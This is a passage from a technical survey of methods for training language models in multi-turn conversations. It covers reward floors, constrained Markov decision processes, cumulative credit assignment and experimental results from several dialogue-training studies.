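| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 24.3 |

They also trained their own model on single turns. In about 70 per cent of the cases where it failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time.

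Single-turn training does not reward a model for changing its answer after a failure, because it never includes a second attempt. Suppose that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.3. With one attempt, the best policy is always to answer A. With a second attempt after a failure, switching to B raises the overall chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent.

Liu and colleagues relate the repetition to entropy. If a model ignores the history, the probability that two of its answers agree satisfies

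$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2 \;\geq\; e^{-H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its answers. Reward training tends to lower the entropy, which makes repetition more likely. A moderate reward floor should do less harm. In the two-response problem where 10 per cent of the demonstrations choose B, two independent responses agree 82 per cent of the time after imitation, 58 per cent of the time with a floor of 0.3, and always if the model maximises the reward. A floor of 0.9 brings the figure back to 82 per cent, however, and variety alone doesn't teach a model to use the feedback.

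The remedy in the "try again" study is to train models on conversations built from ordinary question sets. After each wrong answer, the trainer adds "try again" to the history, and the model gets up to five attempts. A correct answer receives a smaller reward the later it comes, and repeated answers incur a penalty. On mathematics problems, the success rates of five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher than with single-turn reward training. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate rose from 79.7 to 88.5 per cent.

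Part of this gain may come from how the models were tested. As the set-up is described, the single-turn models drew five independent answers, while the others answered in sequence and were told after each wrong attempt that it was wrong. When Liu and colleagues gave both kinds of model five turns, they found a relative improvement of more than 6 per cent at the peak of training.

The results on multiple-choice questions are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B's success rate was 66.8 per cent after single-turn training and 85.2 per cent with the remedy. But each MMLU question has four options, so a model that never repeats itself finds the answer within five attempts even if it knows nothing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the remedy lowered Llama-3.2-3B's success rate from 44.5 to 39.8 per cent.

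The remedy changes both the data and the objective, and the study does not fully separate their effects. Rewarding late answers as much as early ones gave a similar success rate, so the exact discount seems to matter little. The discount mainly reduced the number of attempts, by about 10 per cent.

### More conversations, same objective

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (*TURNWISE*, 2026) changed the training data but not the objective. They took ordinary prompts, had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded questions to precede them, and had stronger models write the replies. They then trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on these conversations with either a supervised loss or DPO (training on preference pairs).

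Their test uses conversations whose last question also makes sense alone. The model answers that question with and without the earlier turns, and GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. If the replies with the earlier turns win less than 50 per cent of the time, those turns made the model's answers worse. The table also shows scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

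| Training | Win rate against own single-turn reply (%) | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Supervised, plus 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 conversations | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, plus 20,000 conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The largest gains were 12.8 points with supervised training and 9.2 with DPO. A general improvement in chat does not explain the supervised gain. The supervised model's win rate against GPT-4's answers to the same questions asked alone rose from 10.0 to 24.1 per cent in conversations, but only from 23.9 to 25.1 per cent on single questions.

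The supervised version's scores fell by about 5 points on both IFEval and MMLU, while the DPO version's barely fell. Graf and colleagues suspect that supervised training depends more on the quality of the example replies than DPO does. A developer might limit such drops by minimising the supervised loss on conversations with a minimum score on checkable instructions as a constraint, but Graf and colleagues did not test this.

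None of the Olmo models reached 50 per cent, and neither did the larger GPT-5 Chat (40.2 per cent) or GPT-5.2 (47.6 per cent). Qwen 3 8B, which is much smaller than either GPT model, scored 53.2 per cent. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in the test, and the user's questions do not depend on them, so the test does not measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes or how much a clarifying question helps.

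Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied conversations in which the model's own earlier replies can mislead it. The user either reveals a school mathematics problem one piece at a time or states it with wrong numbers and corrects them later. Models often fail in these conversations even when they can solve the same problem given all at once.

Their method uses this single-turn skill as an anchor. The trainer keeps only the histories on which the model does worse than it would with the full problem in one message, and trains the final reply with the reward

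$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \frac{1}{G}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{|y|}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_{\text{full}}, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is the number of replies the trainer samples for each history. The other term is the typical probability that the frozen original model gives to the reply's tokens when given the full problem, $x_{\text{full}}$, at once. This term is high if that model might have written the reply without the misleading history.

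The table gives average scores over three tests: mathematics problems revealed in pieces, programming problems revealed in pieces, and mathematics problems with corrections. GRPO is ordinary training with a reward for correct answers.

| Model | Original (%) | Supervised (%) | DPO (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 58.1 | 48.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
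| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Ordinary reward training accounts for most of the improvement, between 7.5 and 11.9 points, and the anchor adds 1.7 to 5.3. The method trains only the last reply, using stored histories, so these gains don't require a cumulative reward. The anchor could also be used in a single-turn constraint, as a floor on the average of the second term. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on the anchor without checking answers and got results comparable to those of the full method.

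They also compared the anchor with the method of Wu and colleagues (2025), which scores a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. When a simulated user revealed each problem piece by piece, Llama-3.1-8B solved 44.3 per cent of mathematics problems before either kind of training, 43.3 per cent after Wu and colleagues' training and 65.4 per cent with the anchor. Credit for later turns may still be useful in other settings. The user in this test eventually provides all the information anyway, so a model gains little by asking for it, and asking is a large part of what Wu and colleagues' method teaches. The anchor does not teach a model when to ask.

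The explanation for the failures is less well supported than the gains. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90 per cent of wrong final answers to earlier replies, but only for problems that the model usually solved in a single turn. It judged finished transcripts and did not test what would happen if the earlier replies were removed. When Li and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier replies in a broader set of conversations, the average score hardly changed.

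### Crediting a reply for what follows

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest separation of data and objective. Their method, REFUEL, returns to some turn in a conversation, samples two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the history $s$, and lets the model and a simulated user finish both conversations. The difference between the final scores $R$ and $R'$ estimates how much more valuable one reply is than the other. Training then fits the model as closely as possible to

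$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s)} = \eta\,(R-R'),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update and $\eta$ is a step size. In the clarifying-question example from the previous section, asking is worth 1.2 and answering at once is worth 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, one update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. Using only the first-turn rewards, 0.2 and 0.5, would multiply them by 0.74.

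In the previous section's four-way comparison, using the model's own histories and training on any turn each helped slightly. The same pattern appeared with two other update rules, so chance is a less likely explanation. Across the three rules, when the model trained only on the last reply, replacing dataset histories with its own raised the average win rate by 2.0 to 3.7 points. With dataset histories, training on any turn instead of the last raised it by 1.1 to 5.9 points. With the full method, an 8-billion-parameter model also overtook Llama-3.1-70B on the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model remained better on average.

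Another experiment used fixed questions that people had asked in existing conversations, so the model's replies could not influence the user. The table gives win rates on two datasets.

| Response trained | Histories | Anthropic HH (%) | UltraInteract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Dataset | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Last only | Model's own | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Any turn | Dataset | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| Any turn | Model's own | 82.8 | 79.6 |

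On UltraInteract, training on any turn helped when the histories came from the model itself, but severely hurt performance when they came from the dataset. Another update rule gave almost the same poor result, 33.3 per cent, so a single failed run is unlikely to be the cause. Reward hacking also seems unlikely, because the reward model scored these replies far lower than those of the version trained on last replies (−0.25 compared with 0.93). A developer who changes the objective but keeps the dataset histories may therefore end up with a worse model than one who changes neither.

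Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, varied the feedback instead. They trained small language models to teach a simulated student. For single-turn training, a larger model compared two possible replies at one point in a lesson, taking into account their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. For multi-turn training, it compared complete lessons. In both cases, the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons.

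Single-turn training carried over to conversations. With Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge, lessons from the single-turn version beat those from the supervised model 71 per cent of the time for a teacher with 3 billion parameters and 79 per cent for one with 770 million. Multi-turn training beat single-turn training 82 per cent of the time with the larger teacher and 55 per cent with the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to establish that the benefit of multi-turn training grows with size.

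Shani and colleagues also tried a single-turn version whose comparison accounted for how each lesson would continue. It did no better than the version that relied on a guess about the effect, winning 48.5 per cent of comparisons with a smaller judge, and the multi-turn version beat it 59 per cent of the time. One explanation they offer is that the estimates became biased as the teacher changed during training, the same staleness that affects stored estimates of future reward.

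The best results came from a method that compares the teacher's current lessons with one another instead of fitting a reward. With the larger teacher, it beat single-turn training 95 per cent of the time. But it would be awkward to combine with a floor, because its scores are relative to a changing opponent and have no fixed scale. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the results measure how well each method matched that model's preferences, not how well anyone learned.

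### Keeping instructions over many turns

A user who asks for short answers at the start of a conversation usually wants them to stay short. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 50-turn conversations with instructions from real users, such as avoiding pronouns. A language model judged whether each reply followed every instruction that applied at that point.

| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 (%) | Fall for the best model (%) |
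|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26 | up to 12 |
| Three, from the start | 38 | 25 |
| One at first, rising to three | 63 | 40 |
| Added or replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

Part of the 63 per cent fall occurs because the task gets harder: by the end, the model has three instructions to follow instead of one. But models also did worse when they received the three instructions over several turns than when they received them all at the start. When a new instruction replaced an old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, so the length of the conversation alone does not explain the fall.

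Models may also have been unable to see some early instructions, because Canaverde and colleagues cut the oldest turns when a conversation became too long. These cuts cannot explain the 27 per cent fall with random changes, where every active instruction came from the last 15 turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was the only proprietary one, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The test also compares existing models, not training methods, so it cannot show that single-turn training caused the decline.

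*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) does compare training methods. In its conversations of four to eight turns, users add, change and withdraw formatting rules, and programs check the replies. Varshney and Yadav measure how often a model follows the rules in force and how often it relapses, meaning that it still follows a withdrawn rule. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that include types of rule absent from its training.

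| Training | Current rules followed (%) | Relapse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 13.0 |
| Supervised, single-turn | 84.7 | 16.4 |
| Supervised, multi-turn | 85.3 | 24.6 |
| Multi-turn, then preference pairs about current rules | 88.1 | 28.4 |
| Multi-turn, then preference pairs mostly about withdrawn rules | 83.4 | 9.4 |

Single-turn training made the model better at following rules and apparently worse at dropping them when they were withdrawn, although the uncertainty ranges for relapse before and after training overlap. Adding multi-turn data to supervised training made relapse worse still. The model had not lost track of the rules, since it could correctly list the current and withdrawn ones on 92 per cent of turns in familiar conversations. The training examples contained no relapses, but a supervised loss does not directly penalise bad replies.

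The last two rows separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. Both versions started from the same model and used about 930 pairs of replies from the same pool of conversations. They differed mainly in what made the rejected reply worse, and this difference determined whether relapse rose or fell. Each pair compared alternatives for a single reply, so the improvement did not require a cumulative reward. The full method also reduced relapse with Qwen2.5-7B, from 23.0 per cent in the untrained model to 14.4 per cent.

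Of these experiments, this preference stage most closely resembles training on a supervised loss with a second aim. It combines DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred reply, but the supervised loss has a fixed weight of 0.5 and neither part has a threshold. The full training lowered the IFEval score on single-turn instructions from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent. Averaging the trained model's parameters with the original's recovered most of that drop but raised relapse to 15.2 per cent, slightly above its starting level.

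Setting a minimum rate at which the model must follow current rules would probably fail as the pairs about current rules did, because a model can meet that minimum while relapsing more. The developer would need a separate limit on relapse. A program can compute both scores from the conversation history and one reply, so single-turn constraints can use both if the training inputs include conversations in which the user has withdrawn a rule.

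## Writing the constraint over the whole conversation

A program can check a formatting rule one reply at a time, but the benefit of a good question appears only in later turns. To require that benefit, a developer has to set the reward floor on whole conversations. The formulation below extends the reward floor of Dhillon and colleagues to dialogue. They neither proposed nor tested this extension.

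### The dialogue-level problem

Let $\tau = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_T, y_T)$ be a complete conversation and $s_t$ the history up to the user's message at turn $t$. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{conv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{cum}}(\pi_\theta) \geq b.$$

The two averages use different conversations. The supervised loss covers every response in the demonstrated conversations, given the demonstrated history before it. The cumulative reward comes from conversations that the model itself has with a person or a user simulator. The model therefore learns about the consequences of its own mistakes only from the reward.

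The floor applies to an average, so some conversations can still go badly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this objection to limits on expected cumulative cost, which do not directly require each request to stay within its budget. A developer who cares about individual conversations can instead use a chance constraint, such as requiring 95 per cent of them to reach a set cumulative reward.

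### What changes in the gradient

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the floor, the gradient of the training loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} G_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-1}r(s_k,y_k).$$

The first part is ordinary supervised training, summed over turns. In the second part, $G_t$ replaces the response's own reward, so each response gets credit for the reward from its turn onward. In the clarifying-question example, asking gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.2. Rewards from earlier turns drop out because the response cannot affect them. Including them would add the same amount to the weight of every response the model might give at that turn, which would add noise without changing anything on average.

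The multiplier and the log barrier work as before, with $J_{\text{cum}}$ in place of the average reward, but their settings may need to change. If the trainer sums both the loss and the reward over ten turns instead of averaging them, the correct multiplier stays the same but any shortfall is ten times as large. The same step size then moves the multiplier ten times as far at each update, which may make training oscillate.

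### Why the problem can stay convex

In single-turn training, convexity guaranteed that some fixed weight on the reward gives the same solution as a floor on the reward. For dialogue, whether this argument holds depends on which probabilities it uses, because cumulative reward is not linear in the probabilities of single responses. Suppose a user asks for two measurements in successive turns, and the cumulative reward is 1 if both replies use the same unit and 0 otherwise. A policy that always uses metres earns 1, as does one that always uses feet. Averaging their probabilities turn by turn gives a policy that picks a unit at random each time and earns only 0.5 on average.

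Choosing one of the two policies at the start and keeping it for the whole conversation earns 1. A model that sees the history can do the same by picking a unit at random and then repeating it. The right quantity to average is the probability of a whole sequence of responses, given the user's messages:

$$m_\pi(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Assume that the user is fixed, meaning that the probability of each user reply depends on the history but not on which model wrote it. The user can still react to what the model says. If $U(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities of the user's messages and $R(\tau)$ is the conversation's cumulative reward, then

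$$J_{\text{cum}}(\pi) = \sum_\tau U(\tau)\,m_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad L_{\text{conv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log m_\pi(\tau)\big].$$

The reward is linear in $m_\pi$ and the supervised loss is convex in it. Averaging two policies' sequence probabilities gives those of another valid policy, as the example with units illustrates. So the problem is convex, and strong duality holds if some policy has a finite supervised loss and a reward above the floor. As in the single-turn case, this argument covers all possible policies, not just those a particular network can represent.

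The supervised loss is convex because its terms telescope. If $m_t$ is the product of the probabilities of the first $t$ responses, with $m_0 = 1$, then response $t$ has probability $m_t/m_{t-1}$ and loss $\log m_{t-1} - \log m_t$. The term $\log m_{t-1}$ is not convex, but summing the losses over all $T$ turns with equal weights cancels every intermediate term and leaves $-\log m_T$, which is convex.

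Unequal weights can prevent the cancellation. With a weight $w_t$ on turn $t$, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\big(\log m_{t-1} - \log m_t\big) = -\,w_T\log m_T - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(w_t - w_{t+1})\log m_t.$$

The loss is convex if the weights $w_t$ never increase from one turn to the next. In single-turn training, L3M divides each response's loss by the response's length. Doing the same here sets $w_t = 1/|y_t|$, so the weight increases whenever a demonstrated response is shorter than the one before it, and the loss may not be convex.

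For example, suppose the first response in a two-turn demonstration is twice as long as the second, so their weights are 0.5 and 1. One policy gives the two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The policies' weighted losses are 2.36 and 1.26, which average 1.81. Choosing between the policies with equal probability at the start of the conversation gives the first response probability 0.5 and the second 0.18, for a loss of 2.06. This exceeds the average, so the weighted loss is not convex. Without the weights, all three losses are 2.41.

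Dividing the summed loss by the length of the whole conversation avoids the problem because it gives every turn the same weight. The argument also fails if the trainer keeps retraining the user simulator on conversations with the current model, because $U(\tau)$ then changes with the policy.

In the example with units, the user's messages are always the same, so the conversation behaves like one long response. Suppose 60 per cent of demonstrated conversations keep to one unit, divided evenly between metres and feet, and the developer wants 90 per cent. The multiplier is then 3.33, and the supervised loss rises by 0.31, the same increase as in the two-response problem. The entire increase comes from the second response, because starting with metres is as good as starting with feet.

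### What the new constraint costs

Single-turn training needs only the model's response and a score, but a batch of 64 ten-turn conversations needs 640 responses from the model and nearly as many user messages from a simulator. Training also checks the constraint on conversations with simulated users, so a model that meets the floor in training may miss it with real users.

The average reward can be harder to estimate from whole conversations, even with the same number of responses. If each response scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average over 640 independent responses has a standard error of 0.02. In 64 ten-turn conversations, the scores within a conversation are probably correlated, since a frustrated user tends to stay frustrated. In the extreme case where all ten scores in each conversation are the same, the standard error is 0.06. Both methods of setting the weight depend on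 the estimated average reward.

Noise also makes it harder to credit the right response. Suppose one opening response leads to a cumulative reward 0.3 higher than another does, and each turn adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.15, the trainer would need about 220 ten-turn conversations for each opening. If the whole effect appeared in the first reward, 22 for each would be enough.

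REFUEL's paired continuations make it clearer which response mattered. But branching at every turn of a ten-turn conversation would take 110 model responses instead of ten, since each of the two branches at turn $t$ needs $11 - t$ responses.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual framework for limits on cumulative quantities is the constrained Markov decision process, which most of the work below traces to a 1999 book by Altman. It adds one or more costs $c_i$ to an ordinary decision process and asks for

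$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1}r(s_t,y_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1}c_i(s_t,y_t)\Big] \leq d_i.$$

A reward floor of $b$ fits this form as an upper limit of $-b$ on the cost $-r$. The supervised loss does not fit as the objective, because it averages over the demonstrators' histories, while the objective in this form sums rewards over the model's own histories. Methods for constrained Markov decision processes therefore handle only the constraint in the dialogue-level problem.

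The size of a step changes the cumulative reward only if rewards are discounted. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token as an action, while dialogue systems usually treat each response as one. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives after a 120-token response counts for only 30 per cent of its value, so training would favour shorter responses. Discounting per turn avoids this.

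In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) work within this framework. They learn both the reward and the costs from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour, then train a policy with adjustable multipliers. The demonstrations affect the policy only through the learned reward and costs. They tested the method on a text-based navigation task, not a conversation.

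### Service agents with a voucher budget

Gao, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan built the closest dialogue system with a true cumulative constraint (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). Their agent handles complaints about late, damaged or incomplete food orders. It can offer vouchers, but should do so at a rate below 30 per cent. Their method, InteractCS-RL, maximises customer satisfaction and the quality of each reply under this limit.

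The customer is a 32-billion-parameter language model, larger than the agents, which have 7 and 14 billion parameters. It follows a profile, based on real service records, that sets its communication style, temper, demands and willingness to share information. Conversations last up to 15 rounds. At the end, the customer rates its satisfaction, and a language model scores every reply against a list of service principles.

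For each reply, the trainer adds the final satisfaction score to the reply's own quality score and subtracts $\lambda$ if the reply offers a voucher. The normalised result is the reply's weight in the policy gradient. This only approximates the gradient derived above. The satisfaction score counts towards every reply, but the voucher penalty applies only to the reply that offers it. An earlier reply that led the customer to expect compensation is not penalised for the later voucher.

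To reduce oscillation, Gao and colleagues update the multiplier with a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard tool in engineering. If $e_k$ is the amount by which the voucher rate exceeds its limit at step $k$, the rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\lambda_k + K_P e_k + K_I\sum_{j\leq k} e_j + K_D(e_k - e_{k-1}),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Big).$$

With only the $K_P$ term, this is the ordinary multiplier update with an upper limit. The $K_I$ term responds to accumulated violations, and the $K_D$ term to how fast the violation is changing.

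The table compares the constrained models with models trained by supervised learning on about 2,000 good conversations. Satisfaction is scored from 1 to 5, and the hard setting has less cooperative customers.

| Model | Satisfaction, hard | Voucher rate, hard (%) | Satisfaction, easy | Voucher rate, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised | 2.00 | 41.7 | 2.16 | 42.9 |
| 7B, constrained | 2.74 | 30.8 | 2.82 | 34.6 |
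| 14B, supervised | 2.15 | 45.0 | 2.13 | 44.6 |
| 14B, constrained | 3.05 | 27.5 | 3.21 | 28.7 |

Both constrained models raised satisfaction and offered fewer vouchers, but only the larger one met the limit. The smaller one clearly missed it in the easy setting, where the spread over three tests was 1.9 points. The customers were language models, so the satisfaction scores are weak evidence about real customers.

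Further runs with the smaller model tested the controller. Without a cost term, the voucher rate was 38.8 per cent. A simpler multiplier update gave 34.5 per cent. A fixed weight gave 24.6 per cent and the lowest satisfaction of the four versions (2.52). A smaller fixed weight might have come closer to 30 per cent, but the comparison included only one fixed weight. Satisfaction was 2.60 without a cost term and 2.74 with the full method. This gap must come from the optimiser, chance or the other reward in the objective, so it is not evidence that the limit improves service.

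*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) applies the same framework to a programming assistant that can ask questions before it writes code. It limits the average number of questions per conversation and sets a soft limit of four turns. A user simulator counts the separate questions in each message, so the model can't evade the question limit by putting several in one message. The paper's stated objective is reward alone, without a supervised loss.

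### A constraint without a threshold

*One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, MORE, as treating reasoning functions as constraints. ByteDance uses it for customer service and for phone calls that promote a loan product. The agent must state facts such as the customer's credit limit and interest rate correctly and also sound natural.

For each batch, the trainer first rewards the model for filling in missing facts about a customer and for calculating quantities such as interest. It then freezes a copy of the model and trains the model on the quality of its replies, with a fixed-coefficient KL penalty towards the frozen copy. It sets no threshold for how accurate the reasoning must be. In this report's terms, the method therefore handles reasoning through a fixed penalty, although the frozen copy changes with each batch.

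The trainer also adjusts the weights on the measures of reply quality. It ranks the measures by gradient size and gives the one with the largest gradient a weight of 1, with the other weights decreasing in equal steps. A measure can keep a high weight after it has reached a satisfactory level, because the size of its gradient does not indicate whether the reply is good enough. The model learns from logged histories, and each reply gets its own score, with no credit for later turns. Human replies enter the reward through a measure of word overlap, but the objective has no supervised loss.

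In the loan-promotion task, MORE scored 1.65 for naturalness and 1.55 for reasoning, compared with 0.77 and 1.20 after supervised training. Combining the two training stages into one reduced these scores to 1.22 and 1.39, which supports keeping them separate. Li and colleagues also ran a 14-day trial with real customers. The share of contacted customers who completed the intended action on the same day rose by 30.09 per cent in relative terms, and customer-service satisfaction rose by 1.12 per cent. The trial compared the system with a scripted caller and a tool that retrieves stored answers, so it shows that the system was useful but does not test its training method against another.

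### Systems that keep a supervised loss

Prajapat and Toshniwal (2024), in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two aims in the simplest way. They train a small version of GPT-2 on recorded conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, and minimise

$$L_{\text{LM}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{RL}}, \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\log P(\hat{y})\cdot\text{Reward}.$$

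Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the supervised loss and $\hat{y}$ is the text the model generates by always choosing the most probable token. The weight of 0.8 came from a manual search and stays fixed during training.

The reward combines task success with BLEU, a measure of overlap with the recorded text. Its printed form is $\alpha\cdot\text{Success} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{BLEU} + 1$, with $\alpha = 3$. This gives BLEU a weight of −2, so the formula rewards the model for differing from the recorded replies. Because of the added 1, an unsuccessful conversation can also have a positive reward, and training then makes its text more likely.

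The success rate rose to 84.6 per cent, from 82.0 per cent for the same model trained only on the supervised loss, and BLEU fell from 17.64 to 16.80. With 1,000 test conversations, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gain is only weak evidence of an improvement. Task success depends on the whole conversation, but the user's messages come from the recordings and stay the same whatever the model writes.

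Another approach puts the reward inside the supervised loss. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, collect conversations from the untrained model, score each one as a whole, and then imitate all of them in proportion to their scores. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, gives the objective as

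$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untrained model. Since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive number $u$, this objective plus a constant is a lower bound on the expected reward, provided that no reward is negative. The user's probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$.

This objective fixes how strongly the reward can influence the model. If the user's turns are scripted and the policy can be any distribution, the solution multiplies each conversation's old probability by its reward and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, two equally likely conversations with rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 end up with probabilities of one third and two thirds, which raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.67. The objective has no setting that a developer could adjust to raise the average to 0.70.

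Mukherjee and colleagues prefer a variant, SWiFt, that measures each reward relative to other conversations on the same task. Conversations with below-average rewards get negative weights, so the lower bound no longer applies. They tested SWiFt with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions. The user followed a script, asking for an answer, encouraging more thought, then asking for a final answer, so the test did not measure whether the model benefits from asking questions. The table gives accuracy on three of the sets, with GPT-4o's overall score out of 10, which was also the training reward, in brackets.

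| Method | ARC (science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | CoSQL (databases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.7% (6.47) | 27.7% (5.87) | 20.0% (5.65) |
| Supervised, best conversations only | 69.9% (6.67) | 60.0% (5.34) | 61.7% (5.28) |
| SWiFt | 79.9% (7.19) | 70.3% (5.59) | 65.0% (4.87) |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments and was among the best two in 10. But on the database questions, the training reward fell by 0.78 points while accuracy more than tripled, so GPT-4o's score was evidently a poor guide to correct answers there. A floor at the untrained model's score would at least have made the conflict visible, because the trained model would have fallen below it.

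### Learning values through a supervised loss

In Q-SFT, Hong and colleagues use two copies of a language model. One copy learns to imitate stored conversations with the usual supervised loss. The other learns how much cumulative reward to expect after each token, but its training still resembles supervised training. The loss puts a weight $w$ on the token in the data and spreads the remaining $1-w$ over the other tokens, with

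$$w = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p_\theta(a'\mid s')}{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a'\mid s')}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the second copy, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is a possible next token and $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the policy behind the data, which the first copy approximates. Rewards are scaled so that no total exceeds 1. The second copy's probability for a token reflects both the token's value and its frequency in the data, and the division removes the effect of frequency. Hong and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the learned probability is at most the token's best achievable value and at least that value times the token's frequency. For a rare token, the lower limit can be far below the true value.

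When the model generates text, it combines the two copies:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\phi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,p_\theta(a\mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the imitating copy. This form comes from a problem that maximises value under a cap on the KL divergence from the data. In practice, Hong and colleagues choose $\beta$ by hand and never set the cap itself.

In Twenty Questions, where the player loses one point for each question before the correct guess, a supervised model with 345 million parameters scored −17.3, the same as the average in its training data. Q-SFT scored −13.1. In a simulated shopping task, Q-SFT raised the score from 0.55 to 0.63. The training conversations came from GPT-3.5. Q-SFT needed no simulator during training because these conversations already contain the other speaker's reactions.

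Because $\beta$ applies only during generation, a developer could adjust it without retraining. She could run trial conversations and raise $\beta$ until the average cumulative reward reaches a chosen minimum. This would be a simple constrained method, with the minimum determining $\beta$ instead of hand-tuning. Hong and colleagues did not try it, and a larger $\beta$ might not always raise the reward, because the learned values could contain errors.

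### The missing combination

The table compares these systems with L3M.

| System | Supervised loss | True constraint | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | Yes | Yes, floors on average rewards | No |
| InteractCS-RL | No | Yes, cap on the voucher rate | Yes |
| *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* | None in the stated objective | Yes, caps on questions and turns | Yes |
| MORE | No | No, fixed KL penalty | No |
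| Prajapat and Toshniwal | Yes | No, fixed weight | Partly, whole-conversation success with recorded users |
| SWiFt | Only as reward-weighted imitation of its own conversations | No | Yes, one score per conversation |
| Q-SFT | Yes, in a separate copy | No, hand-tuned weight | Yes |

A brief literature search found no dialogue system with all three features, though one may exist. Related combinations do exist in general reinforcement learning. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) imitate expert behaviour under the constraints that the experts' actions imply, and adjust the multipliers during training (*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*). *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats imitation as matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. In a conversation, where the state is the whole history, these frequencies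 are the probabilities of partial conversations, so the approach is close to the convex formulation above.

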